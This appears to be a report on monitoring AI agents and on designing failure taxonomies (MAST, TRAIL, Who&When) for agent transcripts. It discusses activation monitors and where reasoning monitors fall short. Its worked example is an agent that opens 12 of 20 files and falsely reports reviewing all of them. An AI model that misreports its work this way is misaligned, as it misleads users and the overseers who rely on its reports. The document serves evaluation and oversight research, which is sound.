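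Written reasoning may become less useful for monitoring even without such a penalty. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic's interpretability team has therefore made monitors of models' internal activity a priority.

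Some monitors read a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, instead of the text it writes. According to Lindsey, Anthropic already runs monitors in production based on methods that translate activations into words, but these methods aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary defence.

These monitors could be especially useful when an agent skips part of a task, writes a report that looks complete, and never mentions the omission in its reasoning. They are less likely to help with honest mistakes. An agent that misunderstands the coupon rule and refunds $60 may show no internal sign of deception, so the shop would still need to check the amount.

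## How should a classification of agent failures be designed?

A failure taxonomy is a set of categories for recording what went wrong in a bad run after a monitor or reviewer has found it. Developers use taxonomies to decide what to fix and what to monitor, and to compare models.

A classification needs somewhat different categories depending on its use. Developers fixing a problem need categories that distinguish causes, because the same outcome can have several. *ProbeAgent* (2026) gives the example of a missing file, which may result from a failed write or from another mistake that needs a different correction. Comparing models over several years requires categories that stay the same, and monitoring requires categories that software can recognise.

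Patel, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *AssetOpsBench*, show how a taxonomy can help with diagnosis. They tested teams of agents on industrial maintenance tasks, such as forecasting a chiller's energy use, and sorted 881 transcripts by type of failure. In about 10% of cases, an agent failed to ask for clarification. The researchers then let the subordinate agents ask the main agent questions during a task, and Llama 4 Maverick's completion rate rose from 59% to 66%.

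### From transcripts to a codebook

Researchers usually build a taxonomy in five steps:

1. They read a sample of transcripts without fixed categories and note what went wrong in their own words.
2. They group similar notes into categories.
3. They write a codebook, which defines each category and gives rules for borderline cases.
4. Several people (the coders) label the same transcripts independently, compare their labels and revise the definitions where they disagree.
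5. They label the remaining transcripts, often with an LLM judge.

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, used this approach to build MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy. They started from 150 transcripts of systems in which several agents work together. After three rounds of comparing labels, their coders reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. Kappa measures how far two coders agree beyond what chance would produce:

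κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two people label 100 runs and each marks ten as containing a false claim. They both mark five of the same runs and both leave 85 unmarked, so they agree on 90% of runs. If they labelled at random at the same rates, they would both mark 1% of runs and both leave 81% unmarked, so they would agree on 82% by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. Patel and colleagues tested a GPT-4.1 judge that agreed with human experts only 69% of the time but had the same kappa, because chance agreement was much lower.

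The difference between raw agreement and kappa matters for rare categories, where coders can agree on most runs just by marking the category absent. When Cemri and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 apply MAST, it matched the human labels 89% of the time, but kappa was only 0.58. *MAESTRO* (2026) also reports that LLM judges disagreed about the type of failure even when given the same inputs and definitions.

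A high kappa shows that coders apply a category consistently, but the category may still not be useful. Coders who have spent three rounds discussing the definitions may also agree with each other more than newcomers who have only the codebook.

Some researchers start from existing research instead of transcripts. Albayaydh and colleagues collected more than sixty named categories from the papers they reviewed and merged them into six clusters, though they acknowledge that another team might draw the boundaries differently. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (Vinay, 2025) describes fifteen modes, many drawn from earlier work, including MAST. This approach is quicker, but it is likely to leave out failures that earlier researchers overlooked.

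### The main schemes

MAST has fourteen failure modes in three groups, and a run can have several of them.

| Group | Failure modes |
|---|---|
| System design | Disobeying the task specification; disobeying the agent's role; repeating steps; losing conversation history; not knowing when to stop |
| Misalignment between agents | Resetting the conversation; failing to ask for clarification; drifting from the task; withholding information; ignoring another agent's input; acting differently from one's own reasoning |
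| Checking the work | Premature termination; no or incomplete verification; incorrect verification |

Three other schemes record different things about a failure.

| Scheme | Source of the transcripts | What coders record |
|---|---|---|
| MAST | Seven multi-agent systems, using models such as GPT-4o | Which of the fourteen modes occurred |
| TRAIL | o3-mini on research questions and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on coding tasks | Each error's category, location, evidence and impact |
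| Who&When | Agent teams built on GPT-4o, and Magentic-One, a ready-made team of five agents | The responsible agent, the decisive step and the reason |
| AgentDebug | Runs on household tasks (ALFWorld), research questions (GAIA) and online shopping (WebShop) | The part of the agent where the failure began |

*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) sorted 841 errors from 148 transcripts into more than 20 categories, covering reasoning, planning and faults in the surrounding system. Formatting errors and failures to follow instructions made up 42% of the errors. That share may be higher than usual because the researchers gave the coding agent extra constraints, such as output limits, to induce errors. About 44% of the errors in these two categories had a low impact, so the most common errors weren't necessarily the most harmful.

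Deshpande and colleagues report that reviewers who checked 63 labelled transcripts changed the labels on between 5% and 6% of the spans, which are the individual recorded operations in a run. This measure of agreement is hard to compare with MAST's kappa. Fewer than a third of the spans contained an error, so reviewers could agree about many of them because nothing had gone wrong. The reviewers also started from existing labels, and accepting a label is easier than choosing the same one independently.

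Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, created Who&When to identify where a failure began. They call an error decisive if correcting it would have turned the failed run into a success. For agent *i* acting at step *t*:

Δ(*i*, *t*) = 1 if correcting that action would have made the run succeed, and 0 otherwise

Coders record the earliest step for which Δ is 1, which is difficult to judge from the transcript. The three experts were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and spent about 84 hours on 184 failures, or about 27 minutes per failure. Automatic methods reached at most 53.5% accuracy in naming the responsible agent and 14.2% in naming the step.

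*AgentDebug* also looks for the root cause, since one early error can lead to many others. Its taxonomy divides failures among memory, reflection, planning, action and the surrounding system. Feedback based on these diagnoses raised task success by up to 26% in relative terms, which suggests that finding the cause is worth some effort.

Several schemes build on these ideas. *AgentRx* (2026) gives coders yes-or-no questions for each category, such as whether the agent skipped an action that the policy required. According to Microsoft's *Systematic debugging for AI agents*, the aim of AgentRx is to find the moment when a run can no longer recover. *AgentAtlas* (2026) keeps AgentRx's nine categories but adds separate fields for the kind of mistake and its impact. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) groups ten failure modes by whether they appear in the agent's reasoning, its control of the run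 or its actions.

### How a scheme goes out of date

All the models named in the table above date from early 2025 or earlier. As agents change, a scheme built on their transcripts can become less informative in three ways.

Some of a classification's categories may become empty when models change or when agents work together differently. On IT-Bench, for example, losing the conversation history was a serious problem for one model but never happened to Gemini 3 Flash. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studied agents that each keep their own private context. Three MAST modes (repeating steps, losing history and resetting the conversation) had no counterpart in its scheme because they assume a shared process. The paper also added categories, such as "undiscovered capability", for failures with no equivalent in MAST.

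An empty category may still be worth keeping. Faults such as failed connections to outside services were already rare in TRAIL, but Deshpande and colleagues point out that they can be catastrophic and hard to recover from.

One broad category in a classification may absorb most of the failures. *LifelongAgentBench* (2025) has four failure modes. Three describe runs that visibly end in failure because the agent never submits an answer, breaks the required format or exceeds the context limit. The fourth, "incorrect final submission", covers every correctly formatted answer with the wrong content. If agents stop failing in the first three ways, nearly every failure will fall into the fourth, and a developer will learn only that the answer was wrong. The "Completed" category in AgentBench has the same weakness. In Microsoft's ThinkingBox, the "tool usage" label already covered 97% of GPT-6 Astra's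 failures.

A third problem is that one label may combine behaviours that users would want to distinguish. In MAST, "premature termination" means ending a task before the agents have exchanged the necessary information or met the objectives. Sebin and colleagues describe it as "giving up too soon". The label covers an agent that stops halfway, whether it admits this or claims to have finished. METR's label for abandoning a task had a similar problem. *ACCORD* (2026), which sorts failures by GPT-5-mini, combines giving up with running out of steps, although the agent chooses only the first.

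AssetOpsBench provides the clearest evidence that MAST leaves out false claims. After applying the fourteen modes, Patel and colleagues let a model suggest up to two new ones for each transcript. It suggested "overstatement of task completion" 122 times, "ineffective error recovery" 160 times and "extraneous or ambiguous output formatting" 110 times. Some of these may overlap with existing modes, since an agent that overstates its progress has often failed to verify it. The agents used models from around the same time as MAST, such as GPT-4.1 and Llama 4, so the gap probably existed from the start and would matter more as false claims became a larger share of failures.

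### One run under three schemes

Suppose a user asks an agent to review all 20 files in a payments service. The agent opens 12 of them in its first 13 steps and starts writing its report at step 14. It writes "I reviewed all 20 files and found no defects", but one of the unopened files has a serious defect.

| Scheme | Likely labels | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| MAST | Disobeying the task specification; premature termination; possibly incomplete verification | The false claim, the step and the harm |
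| TRAIL | Failure to follow instructions at step 14; an unsupported statement in the report; an impact rating for each | That the unsupported statement was about the agent's own work |
| Who&When | The reviewing agent; step 14; a written reason | The false claim, unless the coder happens to mention it |

If the agent had instead written "I reviewed 12 of the 20 files and found no defects in those", its report would have been honest, but MAST and Who&When would probably have given the run the same labels.

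TRAIL comes closest to distinguishing the two reports, because only the false one contains an unsupported statement. But its category for unsupported statements, a kind of hallucination, also covers an invented wind speed in Paris, so a count of hallucinations wouldn't show how often agents lie about finishing. TRAIL's impact rating may also be wrong, because its coders didn't check information outside the transcript, and this transcript contains no sign of the defect.

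Who&When can't count the false claim as the decisive error, because correcting it would not have revealed the defect. Reading the other eight files might have, but in the file reviews by Smyth and colleagues, agents that had read all the relevant lines still failed to report about one defect in six.

A coder might never see the run. If the defect had been in one of the 12 opened files and the agent had reported it, a benchmark that checked only for the defect would have passed the run. Who&When contains only failed runs, so it would exclude this one, even though the claim about the 20 files would still be false.

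### Separate fields for separate questions

Given these gaps, it is probably better to record several facts about each error than to look for one category that covers everything. A record for the file review could look like this:

| Field | Entry | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Stopped reading after 12 files | An expert has to read the transcript |
| Step | 14 | Slow, and coders are often unsure |
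| Honesty of the report | False claim of a full review | Low if the software logs which files the agent opened |
| Cheapest revealing check | Comparing the report with that log | Depends on what the reviewer can access |
| Consequence | Missed a serious defect | Someone has to find the defect first |

The honesty field is probably the most valuable addition, and filling it in can take little work. It needs at least four values: the agent admits the problem, doesn't mention it, makes a false claim, or makes no report. Advani's phrase-matching rule agreed with human labels more often than GPT-5 did (83.5% of the time for GPT-5). But phrase matching works only if agents keep using the phrases it looks for, and someone still has to check whether each claim is true.

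The field for the easiest check that would reveal an error would show directly whether failures are becoming harder to notice. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) already makes a related distinction. It uses mainly fixed rules to find system errors, such as tool calls the software can't read, and an LLM judge guided by people to find errors in the task itself. A developer could extend this distinction to the scale used earlier, which runs from a glance to expert study. Each error needs its own entry, because comparing the report with the log would reveal the unopened files but not the defect inside one of them.

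A classification also needs separate fields for cause and consequence, because the same cause can have very different consequences. Skipping a file, for example, may do no harm or may expose customers' payment details. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026) separates types of fault, symptoms and root causes. One practitioner surveyed for the paper suggested also separating output in the wrong format from output that looks valid but is logically wrong.

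The step at which the agent failed is the easiest field to leave out of routine records. It is useful for repairing a system, but the Who&When results suggest that neither people nor models identify it reliably. A team could record it only for failures it intends to fix.

In TRAIL, labelling one transcript and checking the labels took almost two hours, so a team with limited resources would do better to record honesty and consequence for a random sample than to fill in every field for a few striking failures.

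### One label or several

Giving each failure one label makes the results easy to compare, because the shares add up to 100%. *Aegis* (2025) does this by labelling only the first sub-task that the agent failed, ignoring mistakes that the agent corrected without affecting the result. This is a sensible way to find the first cause, but in the file review it would label only the decision to stop reading and omit the false report that came later.

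Giving a failed run several labels records each of its problems but makes each label's share harder to interpret. *UniACE* (2026) divides the number of times each label appears by the total number of labels. Suppose ten runs fail, all with a reasoning error and five also with an invalid tool call. Reasoning errors then make up 10 of the 15 labels, or 67%, although they occur in every failed run.

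A reasonable compromise is to allow several labels per run, mark one as the main cause, and report the percentage of runs with each label. Coders will sometimes disagree about the main cause, so a study should measure agreement on that choice separately.

### Runs that passed

Who&When, Aegis and UniACE label only failed runs. That saves work, but it leaves out corrupt successes and makes it hard to tell which behaviour causes failures. Sebin and colleagues labelled both kinds of run. Incorrect verification was 52% more common in Gemini 3 Flash's failed runs than in its successful ones, while repeating steps was often harmless. They call incorrect verification the strongest predictor of failure but also list it among the problems from which agents can recover. Both can be true, but they couldn't have learned that agents recover from it by labelling only failed runs.

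Labelling as many passed runs as failed ones doubles the work, and most of the extra runs may contain nothing of interest. A smaller random sample of passed runs would be enough to show whether a behaviour is also common in successful runs, but it would be less useful for finding rare corrupt successes.

### Changing the categories

A taxonomy needs an "other" category, and if many failures end up there, the taxonomy may be missing categories. AgentRx requires coders who choose "other" to describe the failure in their own words, which gives researchers material for a new category. A team could decide in advance to reread these cases once they exceed, say, one in ten failures. It should also reread the cases in any named category that grows very large, because a broad label like "wrong answer" can hide different kinds of failure just as "other" can. However, rereading takes expert time, and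 adding a category for every unusual case would soon make the codebook unmanageable.

When the categories change, coders need to relabel old transcripts with the new ones. Otherwise, if a team splits "premature termination" into honest stopping and false claims in 2026, its 2025 figures will contain only the combined total, and false claims will seem to have begun in 2026. Translating the old labels can't solve this because they don't record which kind of termination occurred. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) had to use a language model to convert its own written assessments into TRAIL's categories, and any such conversion can introduce errors.

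Relabelling requires the team to keep the transcripts, which take up space and may contain private data. At TRAIL's pace, relabelling its 148 transcripts would take roughly 280 hours. Relabelling a random sample from each year would take less time. An LLM judge could label more transcripts, but the team should use the same judge for old and new ones, since a change of judge could look like a change in the agents, and should check the judge's labels against human labels for both.

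Finally, researchers should publish counts alongside percentages. Patel and colleagues report that overstatement of task completion accounted for 23.8% of cases. This seems to be a percentage of about 513 newly suggested labels, not of the 881 transcripts. If each case came from a different transcript, overstatement occurred in about 14% of transcripts, and a reader who took 23.8% as the rate per run would overestimate it by more than two-thirds. Publishing the number of runs attempted, failed and labelled would prevent this mistake with little extra work, provided the team chose the labelled runs at random or explains how it chose them.
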